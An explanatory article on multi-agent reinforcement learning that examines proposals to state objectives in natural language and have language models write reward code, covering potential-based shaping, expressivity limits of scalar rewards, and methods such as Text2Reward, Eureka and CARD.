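# Specifying Objectives in Natural Language Instead of Hand-Written Rewards in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

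## How rewards work when several agents learn together

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots, vehicles or units in a video game, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. The agents learn from a number called the reward, and an engineer usually writes the rule that produces it. This rule is hard to get right for one agent and harder for a team. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) therefore proposes that people state the objective in words and let a language model supply the reward. A simple example with two robots and a few screws shows the difficulty, but it requires some background first.

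### From one agent to a team

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard picture for a single agent. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

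return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards, and it is the algorithm's only measure of a policy, so a policy that earns a high return in a way the engineer never imagined still counts as good.

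A Markov game extends this setting to n agents. Each agent picks an action, and together these form the joint action. The probability of each next state depends on the current state and the joint action. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) sets out the general definition, in which every agent has its own reward function. A cooperative Markov game is the special case in which all agents receive the same reward. This shared reward, the task reward, defines success and often arrives only when the task is complete. Usually each agent also sees only part of the state. For example, a robot at one end of a workbench may not know whether its partner has gripped the other end of the tabletop. Researchers call a cooperative game with partial observation a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.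 The team aims to maximise the expected discounted sum of the shared reward.

Partial observation makes training harder, but this can be avoided because training usually happens in a simulator that has the full state. Multi-agent methods therefore commonly use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the training algorithm can use all the information in the simulator, but the finished policies must run on each agent's own observations. Many of the experiments on language-written rewards use MAPPO or QMIX, two algorithms of this kind.

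MAPPO is the multi-agent version of proximal policy optimization, a method that shifts a policy towards actions that turned out better than expected and limits how far each update can move it. A second neural network, the value function, provides the expectation by estimating the return from the current state. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021), this network receives global information, because it is used only in training, while each agent's policy receives only the local observation. MAPPO learns from fresh experience rather than from a long-term store of past experience.

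In QMIX, each agent has a network that estimates the value of each of its possible actions from what it has seen so far, and a mixing network combines the estimates for the chosen actions into one value for the whole team, Q_tot. An older method, VDN, adds the agents' estimates together. *QMIX* (2018) imposes one constraint on the mixing: if any agent's estimate goes up, Q_tot must not go down (∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0). When every agent takes the action it rates highest, the joint action is therefore also the best one according to Q_tot, and there is no need to search through the combinations. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that QMIX may fail to approximate the true team value in tasks that do not fit this constraint. In training, as *Weighted QMIX* (2020) describes, the algorithm draws batches of past experience from a replay buffer and corrects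 Q_tot towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Each stored step normally carries the reward computed when the agents took it, which matters if the reward is changed during training.

### Why teams make rewards harder to write

The first of the four difficulties Su and colleagues name is credit assignment, which means working out which agent's actions, and at which moments, produced the team's result. Suppose the two robots finish the table and it collapses. Both receive the same poor reward, which doesn't show whether one robot left a screw loose at step 12 or the other let go of a leg at step 39. One partial remedy is to compare the team's result with what it would have been if a single agent had acted differently, but Su and colleagues object that such comparisons need privileged information and scale poorly as the team grows.

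Teammates also keep changing. A robot's partner is part of its environment, and the partner is learning too. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) describes this as non-stationarity, meaning that the same local state and action lead to different next states at different times, although the rules of the game have not changed. Handing over a leg may be a good move in the first week of training and a bad one in the second, after the partner has learnt to fetch legs for itself. A handover bonus that an engineer tuned in the first week would then encourage a habit that is no longer useful.

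If each of n agents has a possible actions, the team has aⁿ joint actions. Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and ten such robots have 9,765,625. When success depends on one particular combination and the agents begin by acting at random, they may go a very long time without seeing the task reward. Su and colleagues call multi-agent reward design intractable for reasons like these, which is too strong as a claim about learning. On a StarCraft combat map with 27 agents on the learning side, Yu and colleagues report a median win rate of 93.8% for the better variant of MAPPO, against 39.1% for QMIX. They advocate MAPPO, though they gave QMIX a tuning search of equal size. Neither algorithm lists the joint actions. But the benchmark came with a reward that somebody had already designed, so the result doesn't show how hard such a reward is to write.

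The last difficulty is that individual interests can diverge from the team's. A shared reward prevents this in principle, because whatever raises one agent's return raises everyone's. But engineers are tempted to add individual bonuses to ease credit assignment, and these bring the problem back. Two robots that each earn points for their own screws have a reason to compete for screws. Once rewards differ, "the best policy" is no longer well defined, so theorists instead use the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria, some much worse for the team than others.

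### The screw that pays for itself

When the task reward comes only at the end, engineers often try to speed up learning by adding a shaping reward, which gives extra points for intermediate steps. Su and colleagues open their argument with an example, for which they give no figures, of furniture-assembling robots that, after weeks of tuning, maximise their points by picking up and dropping the same screw.

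Suppose two robots build a table that needs four screws. The job takes 20 steps, and the episode ends on the last step, when the team receives a task reward of 10. The engineer adds a bonus of 1 for every screw a robot picks up. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the task reward is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 8.3 at the start. If both robots pick up one screw on the first step and another on the eleventh, the four bonuses are worth about 3.8. The total discounted return for building the table is therefore about 12.1.

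Now let both robots pick up a screw, drop it on the next step, pick it up again, and never build anything. The team earns 2 points on every other step, and the return is

2 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 2 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 100.5

The loop earns about as much reward as eight finished tables. A time limit helps less than expected, because the loop has already earned more than a finished table by the seventh round of pick-ups. The training algorithm is working correctly, since it has found the policy with the higher return. The fault is in the bonus, which rewards picking up a screw but doesn't penalize putting it back.

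The same thing has happened in real experiments. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, 2016).

### Potential-based shaping

The repair is to charge for the return journey exactly what the outward journey paid. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses roughly how promising the state is. When the environment moves from s to s', add the shaping reward

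F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

Σ γᵗF(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)]

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The sum telescopes, and only the two ends survive:

Σ γᵗF(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

So the path between the first state and the last makes no difference to the total.

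For the robots, let the potential Φ be the number of screws off the bench, whether in a gripper or in the table, and set it to zero when the episode ends. When one robot picks up the first screw, Φ rises from 0 to 1 and the team receives 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. If the robot drops it one step later, the team receives 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.99. The two rewards cancel, so the robots gain nothing by repeating the cycle. Standing still with a screw in the gripper loses the team 0.01 points per step.

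| Reward the robots receive | Return from building the table | Return from the pick-and-drop loop |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 8.3 | 0 |
| Task reward plus 1 per pick-up | 12.1 | 100.5 |
| Task reward plus potential-based shaping | 8.3 | 0 |

The first and last rows are identical because shaping changes only the timing of the reward. The robots receive a positive signal on the very first step, when they do something useful, instead of waiting for a finished table that random behaviour may never produce. Shaping then subtracts this early reward later. Devlin and Kudenko show that in Q-learning, a standard value-learning method, adding F has the same effect on behaviour as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial value estimates. This kind of shaping suggests where to explore, and a good potential is close to the true value of each state.

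### What the theorems guarantee

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that for one agent, adding a potential-based reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever the potential. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original task. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, a shaping reward that is not potential-based may lead to a suboptimal policy.

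The boundary term γᴺΦ(s_N) is easy to overlook, but it depends on where the episode stops, which the agent's actions influence. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the example of an agent with two exits. One gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10, and the other gives no reward and has potential 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the shaped reward is 109.9 for the good exit and 990 for the worthless one. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including at a time limit, prevents this. Without that rule, the robots could gain reward by having screws in their grippers when time runs out.

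For teams, Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of the game unchanged, however many agents receive it. They hold the other agents' policies fixed and apply the telescoping sum to the remaining agent. Shaping shifts that agent's return by Φ(s₀) whatever it does, so its best responses stay the same. Lu and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion, with a separate potential for each agent, and also proved the converse. Grześ later showed that the terminal condition matters here too, since a large potential on a bad final state can create an equilibrium that the original game did not have.

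This guarantee is weaker than the single-agent one. A team may have several equilibria, and shaping can change which of them the agents settle on. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two agents. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe outcome with a reward of 9 or to a state where both agents choose an action, and the reward is 10 if their actions match and −10 if they do not. Over 100 runs, unshaped agents reached the best outcome 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%, and a potential that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0%. Agents trained with the second potential settled on the safe outcome. They did not learn to mismatch, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. When Devlin and Kudenko replaced the potential with plain bonuses for entering certain states, including the mismatch state, the agents did learn to mismatch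 and received −10.

Potential-based shaping therefore prevents the screw loop, but a poor choice of Φ, whether by an engineer or a language model, can still steer the team to a mediocre equilibrium. The proofs also assume that Φ is fixed. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) identify this assumption as a limitation of the earlier results. It matters for any scheme that revises the reward during training.

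### The usual test environments

Experiments on these questions often use the same few simulated tasks. In Simple Spread, a few agents move around a flat surface and must cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Level-Based Foraging puts agents and food on a grid and gives each a level. Agents next to a piece of food can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the food's level. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) assigns one agent to each unit in a small battle against the game's built-in opponent. On its 3m map, each side has three marines. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this map along with Simple Spread and Level-Based Foraging. SMAX imitates this kind of combat without the StarCraft game engine, so researchers can run many battles in parallel on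 graphics processors. Overcooked, a simplified version of the video game, places two cooks in a cramped kitchen, where they must fetch ingredients, fill a pot, wait for the soup and serve it without blocking each other.

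## The argument for stating objectives in words

Potential-based shaping removes the screw loop, but an engineer still has to choose the task reward and then the potential. Su and colleagues argue that people can hand most of this work to a language model. Their position paper, which has no experiments of its own, claims that writing rewards by hand for teams of agents is "becoming obsolete". The argument has five premises. Hand-written rewards fail for teams. Words express an intention better than a weighted sum does. Language models can turn words into rewards, and they can also revise those rewards when training goes wrong. Finally, an objective in words is easier for people to inspect and closer to what they want.

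The paper has two abstracts, one stronger than the other. In the PDF, Su and colleagues announce a "fundamental paradigm shift" and "inherent human alignment". On the preprint server's listing page, they write only that recent advances "point toward a shift", and they promise improved alignment. Both abstracts belong to the first version, of 13 January 2026, so the milder one is not a later correction. The body of the paper is just as uneven. It contains both the claim of obsolescence and a much more defensible forecast that, in the near term, language models will draft rewards for engineers to refine.

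### Two pathways

Su and colleagues distinguish two ways of using language in a team of agents. In the first, a language model writes the reward function before training. The agents then learn with a standard algorithm such as MAPPO, and the language model is not used once they are running. In the second, language models control the agents, which share plans and negotiate in ordinary language as they work.

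Su and colleagues warn against conflating the two pathways, but they do so in their own thesis. They promise agents that coordinate through "semantic understanding rather than engineered numerical signals", which describes only the second pathway. Most of their evidence concerns the first. In Eureka, Text2Reward and CARD, a language model writes or refines reward code, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that this work deals mainly with single agents. On the first pathway, the two furniture robots never receive the instruction. They still receive a number at every step, and any information the language model has about what "working together" means affects them only through that number.

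The paper also suggests refining the objective as the team changes. This belongs with the first pathway, except that the language model now changes the numerical reward while the agents are learning from it.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* describes a case between the two pathways, in which a language model writes the agents' policies as Python functions and rewrites them based on how they perform against each other. The paper tests this in Gathering and Cleanup, two games in which individual gain conflicts with the group's good. When the model received measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace as well as the reward, its policies did as well or better on every metric than when it received the reward alone. So a learner that can read a report benefits from more than one number, but MAPPO and QMIX cannot read such a report. The extra measures were still numbers that somebody had defined.

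### How well people write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence for the first premise than the furniture example does. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, they observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions and found two faults. One was overfitting, in which repeated tuning produces a reward that suits the learning algorithm used for the tuning but may not suit another. The other was that the experts judged how good each action was in each state separately, whereas the algorithm maximises the total reward over a whole episode. Rewards written this way could specify the wrong task, as the screw bonus does.

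This supports the claim that people write rewards badly, but not that language models write them better. Both faults could carry over to language models. A model that writes a reward and revises it based on the training results is also working by trial and error.

The premise also depends on the alternatives being inadequate. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from expert demonstrations, and preference learning infers one from people's comparisons between behaviours. Su and colleagues reject both, arguing that the human labour they require grows with the task and the team. That is plausible, but they don't measure this labour or compare it with the labour of checking generated rewards.

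### What a single number can express

The second premise, and the most ambitious, is that a sentence asking robots to collaborate efficiently without collisions is "more expressive than any scalar function", as Su and colleagues put it. A scalar function is one that returns a single number. People understand "collaborate efficiently" to mean little duplicated effort, a sensible division of tasks, smooth handovers and recovery from failures. A formula that adds a weighted completion term to a weighted collision penalty covers only what the engineer thought to include.

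The reward hypothesis, formulated by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish the task from the signal that conveys it to the learner. A sentence states the task and a reward is the signal, so calling language "more expressive" than reward compares two things with different purposes. Abel and colleagues also proved that some tasks cannot be conveyed by any Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current step and not on what happened earlier.

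A small example shows why. Suppose a robot passes two junctions on every trip and can keep left or right at each. The instruction is to keep to one side throughout, and either side will do. Let l₁ and r₁ be the discounted rewards for left and right at the first junction, and l₂ and r₂ those at the second. Each permitted trip must earn more than the trip that starts the same way and then switches sides:

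l₁ + l₂ > l₁ + r₂ and r₁ + r₂ > r₁ + l₂

The first condition requires l₂ > r₂ and the second requires r₂ > l₂, so no reward satisfies both. Abel and colleagues give the similar task of "always move the same direction" on a grid.

A scalar reward can express this instruction if the state at the second junction records which side the robot took at the first. A reward of 1 for matching that side is then enough. The difficulty arose because the state did not include this memory.

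Abel and colleagues also tested how often the problem arises. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Because the sets were random, the experiment doesn't show how often the tasks people care about have no matching reward.

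Another of their theorems partly supports Su and colleagues. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. An engineer may therefore be unable to write one reward function that works in both a warehouse and a hospital. The engineer can avoid this problem by keeping the sentence fixed and having a language model write a new reward for each building.

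### When words do go further

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a scalar reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything that happens in a run, and between lotteries over histories. The preferences must meet four conditions from the theory of expected utility:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
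- **Transitivity:** preferences do not run in circles.
- **Independence:** mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

If all four conditions hold, there is a utility function u over histories whose expected value ranks the options correctly. The reward for each step is then the resulting increase in u, and these increases telescope to the utility of the whole history, much as the shaping terms did. This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, roughly that adding the same first step to two histories may weaken the preference between them but cannot reverse it. The junction rule violates this condition because keeping left at the second junction is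 right after one first step and wrong after the other.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward cannot encode a goal whose values the designer regards as incomparable, because such a goal violates completeness. Independence matters more for engineering because ordinary instructions can violate it. For example, a manager might want as many tables as possible, with an average of no more than one collision per shift.

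| Plan | Tables per shift | Collisions per shift |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 0 |

The manager prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. If a coin toss each morning decides between A and C, the average is 6 tables and half a collision. If it decides between B and C, the average is 7 tables and one collision. Both averages are within the limit, so the manager prefers the second coin toss, which gives more tables. Independence forbids this reversal, because A and B were each mixed with C in the same proportion. No fixed collision penalty can produce both preferences either. If each collision subtracts p tables, preferring A to B requires p > 2, and preferring the second coin toss requires p < 2. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that limits of this kind can also violate continuity.

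So the manager's sentence expresses something that no single reward can rank correctly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general result: a single Markov reward can replace several only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of them. A single reward therefore cannot express most strict priorities or, except in special cases, an objective that judges a team by its worst-off member. They also consider instructions about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". These are easy to state in words, but a scalar Markov reward typically cannot capture them.

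These results concern the ranking of all policies, good and bad. Conveying a single known policy is trivial. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) does it with a reward of +1 when the agent takes the desired action and −1 when it takes any other. But an engineer who could write this reward would already know what the agent should do in every state. Skalse and Abate add that training in complex environments rarely reaches the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training produces.

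English is only one possible replacement for hand-written rewards. Engineers can also keep collisions as a separate number with its own limit, or write the objective in temporal logic. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways to specify an objective and concluded that none was both the most expressive and straightforward to optimise. Their definition requires a specification to rank every policy, which an instruction to cooperate doesn't do until somebody decides what counts as cooperation.

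The limits also apply to the first pathway. If a language model turns the manager's sentence into a program that produces a single reward, that reward cannot rank the three plans and their mixtures correctly. The model could instead write a separate constraint or add memory to the state, but the improvement would come from a better formalism, which a human engineer could also use.

### Where the engineer's work goes

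The third premise, that language models can translate words into rewards, has the most experimental support, though mostly from single-agent experiments. Even if it holds for teams, somebody must still describe the task, supply the environment's code, choose a measure of success and check the result. The reward program must also give each objective a weight. "Minimise collisions while maximising throughput" doesn't specify how much throughput one avoided collision is worth, so the language model chooses the weight if the person doesn't.

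Su and colleagues still rely on a hand-written objective in one of their proposed experiments. Halfway through training, the objective changes from speed to an instruction that safety is now paramount. To measure whether the agents have adapted, they define the new target as 0.3 times speed plus 0.7 times safety. They therefore use a hand-written weighted sum to judge whether the language model has understood the instruction. Stating objectives in words may still save a great deal of time, but it moves the work of designing rewards to the description and the test rather than eliminating it.

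The fourth premise is that a language model can also revise rewards. It would read a description of what the agents did, compare it with the objective and change the code, without waiting days for an engineer. However, a reward that changes during training adds another source of non-stationarity, which Su and colleagues count among the reasons hand-written rewards fail. They concede that frequent changes may destabilise learning. Keddouri and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the reward signal must be stationary.

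### Verifiable rewards

Su and colleagues find further support in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. For a mathematical problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one and typically returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Training then makes high-scoring solutions more likely. Su and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025 that learnt to work in steps and check intermediate results without an explicit curriculum for these habits. They attribute this to "the language objective".

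In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model reads problems and writes solutions in language, but its objective is a numerical score computed by a rule that engineers wrote. In multi-agent terms, this score is a task reward given at the end of an episode. The success of RLVR is therefore at least as good an argument for simple rewards that are hard to fake as for objectives in words.

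The comparison with RLVR is weakest for instructions about teamwork, where it is most needed. A mathematical problem can have a known answer, but "help each other when stuck", one of the instructions Su and colleagues suggest, does not. Someone would have to write a checker for it, which is reward engineering again, or ask a language model to judge, which would make the reward only as reliable as the judge. Su and colleagues acknowledge that RLVR concerns training language models, not multi-agent learning. They present the parallel as a possibility worth investigating, and it can support little more than that.

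### Reading the objective

The last premise is that people can inspect objectives stated in words. A logistics manager can read "minimize delivery time while avoiding collisions" and object to it, which is harder to do with a list of weights. This helps people agree on what a system is for. On the first pathway, however, the robots learn from the program, not from the sentence. The program could contain the screw loop even if the sentence is faultless, and somebody would have to read the code or watch the robots to find it.

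Su and colleagues also argue that language models absorb human preferences because they learn from human writing. This is a reason to expect a model to guess sensibly what "efficiently" means in a warehouse, but that falls well short of the alignment "by default" in their heading. Their own list of challenges includes rewards that look plausible but are wrong or unsafe. For safety-critical uses, they suggest that a human approve every change to the reward.

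### The five proposed experiments

Su and colleagues propose five experiments to test their claims. They name the results of the first, second and fourth experiments that would count against those claims. The table gives the results of the third and fifth that would contradict their hypotheses.

| Experiment | Comparison | Result that would count against the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward design | Generated rewards, with and without refinement, against expert rewards and automated methods | Generated rewards stay worse even after refinement |
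| 2. Transfer | One prompt across different team sizes and layouts, then across four kinds of task | The prompt fails to produce good rewards in new domains |
| 3. Adaptation | Revised rewards against fixed and manually re-tuned ones after a sudden change | Revision brings no faster recovery |
| 4. Team size | Generated against hand-written rewards for 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 agents | Both deteriorate in the same way as the team grows |
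| 5. Readability | 60 people work from either two sentences or about 20 lines of code | The sentences do not help people predict or correct behaviour |

The first experiment is the most informative. It would use tasks in which rewards are known to be hard to write, including joint manipulation and traffic junctions, with ten training runs per condition. Su and colleagues would add new variants of the tasks in case the public benchmarks were in the language model's training data. They expect generated rewards to approach expert performance with about a tenth of the design time. In the second experiment, a transfer would count as successful if the generated reward reached more than 80% of the performance of a baseline built for that domain. Since the model generates new code for each domain, this experiment tests the arrangement supported by Abel and colleagues' theorem.

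The designs of the third and fourth are more open to dispute. The third changes the conditions, for example by increasing the team from four agents to six or changing the friction by 20%. One comparison adjusts the hand-written reward perfectly and immediately, which is a demanding standard. Another delays the manual adjustment by a simulated 24 hours, so a language model that beats it may do so because of the delay. In the fourth, Su and colleagues predict that the design effort for a fixed prompt will stay constant as the team grows, which is close to true by definition because nobody edits a fixed prompt. The plan also includes a hand-written reward that nobody re-tunes, which likewise requires no extra effort, so the useful comparison is how well the agents perform under each.

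The fifth experiment would involve 20 machine-learning researchers, 20 software engineers and 20 experts in the application area. Each participant would predict behaviour in new situations, diagnose a failure from a video and propose a correction. Su and colleagues recognise that a sentence may contain more information than comparable code, which would make the comparison unfair. They estimate that each of the first four experiments would take 500 to 1,000 GPU-hours, which is within reach of a well-equipped laboratory.

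All five experiments concern rewards or the descriptions behind them. None tests agents that coordinate by talking to each other at run time, although the thesis includes this kind of coordination. Even if all five succeeded, they would show only that language models are good at reward engineering, and the agents would still learn from numerical rewards.

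## Writing reward code from a description

Methods that use a language model to write rewards for a team build on a procedure that researchers developed for single robots, where the difficulties specific to teams do not arise.

### The basic loop

The procedure has five steps:

1. A person describes the task and supplies code showing what the simulator can measure, such as the position of each object.
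2. A language model writes a reward program.
3. The software runs the program to catch errors, since generated code sometimes refers to variables that do not exist.
4. A standard algorithm, often PPO, trains a policy on the reward.
5. The language model receives a report on the training and revises the program, and the loop returns to step 3.

For a robot that must put a screw into a hole, the model might write something like this:

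```
def reward(gripper, screw, hole, fitted):
    reach  = -distance(gripper, screw)
    insert = -distance(screw, hole)
    done   = 10 if fitted else 0
    total  = 0.3 * reach + 0.5 * insert + done
    return total, {"reach": reach, "insert": insert, "done": done}
```

The robot learns only from the total reward. The named components are used in the report, which gives the language model a record of how each one changed during training.

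Most versions of the loop also need a measure of success that does not depend on the generated reward, because otherwise a program that returned larger rewards would look better. In robotics benchmarks, this measure is usually a task reward that the benchmark's designers write by hand, for example 1 if the screw is in the hole and 0 if it is not.

### Text2Reward

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, described the simulator to GPT-4 as a short set of Python classes listing the properties of the robot and each object. They also supplied functions for operations such as computing distances and rotations. In one version, they added the reward program for the most similar task in a library. When a generated program crashed, they sent the error message back to the model, repeating this until the code ran.

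Xie and colleagues tested the method on 17 manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer or picking up a cube. On 13 of them, robots trained on the generated rewards learned about as well and as quickly as robots trained on expert-written ones, or better. They had tuned the training settings for the expert rewards, so the comparison did not favour the generated ones.

Su and colleagues quote a different result, a success rate above 94% on new kinds of movement. It comes from six tasks for two simulated robots, including a backflip for a one-legged hopper, none of which had expert rewards. Xie and colleagues watched 100 attempts at each task and judged between 94 and 100 of them successful. The result shows that the model can write a usable reward for an unfamiliar movement, but not how that reward compares with an engineer's.

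Text2Reward revises its reward code using ordinary-language comments from a person who watches a video of the trained robot. The instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down, for example, didn't specify which way up it should be. After a comment about the position of its torso, the next reward produced the intended posture. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first program had been written with an example for reference. Without the example, the improvement was smaller. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, looking only at the videos and learning curves, so the experiment doesn't show how well people outside the field would do.

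### Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) removed the person from the loop. It gave GPT-4 the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and the actions, without the reward function. A script extracted these parts to keep the prompt short and hide the simulator's inner workings.

The model writes 16 reward programs independently. If each had an even chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only about once in 65,000 attempts. In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 programs ran. The software trains a separate policy with each working program and scores the policies with the task reward. The model then receives the program that produced the best policy, along with a report, and writes 16 variations of that program. It may change a weight, replace a straight-line penalty with a curved one, or add a component.

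Ma and colleagues call this evolutionary search. They ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds, which produced up to 400 reward programs per task. Two rounds of 16 programs gave better results than 32 first attempts, so the benefit of revision did not come only from making more attempts.

The report, which they call reward reflection, is a text summary of how each component and the task reward changed during training. For the screw-fitting robot, it might contain these figures:

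| Share of training completed | reach | insert | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.20 | −0.40 | 0% |
| 50% | −0.05 | −0.40 | 0% |
| 75% | −0.02 | −0.40 | 0% |
| 100% | −0.02 | −0.40 | 0% |

The success rate shows only that the robot failed, while the reward components show that it learned to reach the screw but never moved it. The next program might therefore add a reward for closing the gripper. When Ma and colleagues cut the report to only the task score, the average normalised score on one of their two benchmarks fell by 28.6%.

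Another reason Eureka gives for reporting the details of training is that a reward may work well with one learning algorithm and badly with another. But this also means Eureka fits its rewards to the algorithm it trains with, which is the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found in human experts.

### What the headline figures mean

The Eureka abstract reports that the generated rewards outperform expert ones on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Su and colleagues, among others, quote these figures. Nine of the tasks come from Isaac Gym, a robotics simulator, and the other 20 require a pair of robot hands.

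The first figure, 83%, appears to include ties. In the paper's results section, Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the expert rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 of 29. The researchers who designed the tasks wrote the expert rewards and supplied them with the benchmarks. The training settings suited these rewards, as in Text2Reward, but nobody searched through hundreds of alternatives to improve them.

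The average improvement needs more care. For the Isaac tasks, Ma and colleagues normalise each score as follows:

normalised score = (generated − sparse) / |expert − sparse|

Here "sparse" is the result of training on the task reward alone. A score of 1 means the generated reward is as good as the expert's. If the expert reward is barely better than the sparse one, the denominator is tiny and the score can become very large.

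A single task can raise an average normalised score considerably. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka with a newer model, GPT-4o, on seven of the Isaac tasks, and its average normalised score was 2.00. On a task with a cabinet, the sparse reward scored 0.04, the expert reward 0.11 and Eureka 0.52, for a normalised score of 6.9. The average for the other six tasks was only about 1.2, and Eureka did worse than the expert reward at making a four-legged robot run (5.77 against 6.75). The 52% average improvement reported for Eureka could also come largely from a few tasks with poor expert rewards, so the number of tasks on which it beat the expert reward is safer evidence.

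In a smaller experiment in the Eureka paper, Ma and colleagues started the search from the expert's reward on several two-handed tasks. The result beat both the expert's reward and Eureka without that starting point. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. This fits Su and colleagues' more modest forecast that language models and engineers will work on rewards together.

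In the second, a person's written comments replaced the automatic report while a humanoid robot learned to run. The resulting robot was slightly slower than the one from the ordinary search, but a large majority of 20 people preferred its gait. The task reward measured speed but not the stability that people also wanted.

### CARD

Eureka has to train a policy for every working program, which takes a lot of computation. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) try to avoid much of this training. In their method, CARD, the Coder uses a language model to write the reward program, and the Evaluator, which is ordinary software, measures the results and turns them into text.

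The Coder starts from a Python description of the simulator, adapted from Text2Reward, and writes one program instead of 16. If the program crashes, the Coder discards it and asks for a new one, up to ten times. Sun and colleagues prefer this to sending the model the error message, because the model may change the logic of the reward while repairing the code.

The first working program trains a policy. The Evaluator then collects 100 trajectories, each a step-by-step record of one attempt at the task, and can give the Coder three kinds of feedback. Process feedback, like Eureka's report, lists the return, episode length, success rate and reward components at intervals during training. Trajectory feedback gives more detailed figures from the attempts with the highest and lowest returns. Preference feedback indicates that a revised reward ranks failed attempts above successful ones, and it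 requires no new training.

The model also receives the earlier conversation and some general advice, such as to consider rescaling, rewriting or removing a component that hardly changes during training. Sun and colleagues removed each kind of feedback in turn on three tasks, and performance dropped significantly every time.

### The trajectory preference test

Preference feedback comes from Trajectory Preference Evaluation. The Evaluator applies the revised reward to the stored trajectories and checks whether the successful ones receive a higher average reward per step than the failed ones. The strict definition requires the lowest average among successful trajectories to exceed the highest among failed ones. In practice, Sun and colleagues require the order to be correct in more than 80% of cases. CARD trains a policy on the reward only if it passes, and otherwise requests another revision.

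Sun and colleagues use averages because an episode often ends when the robot succeeds. A failed attempt may therefore have a higher total reward simply because it has more steps.

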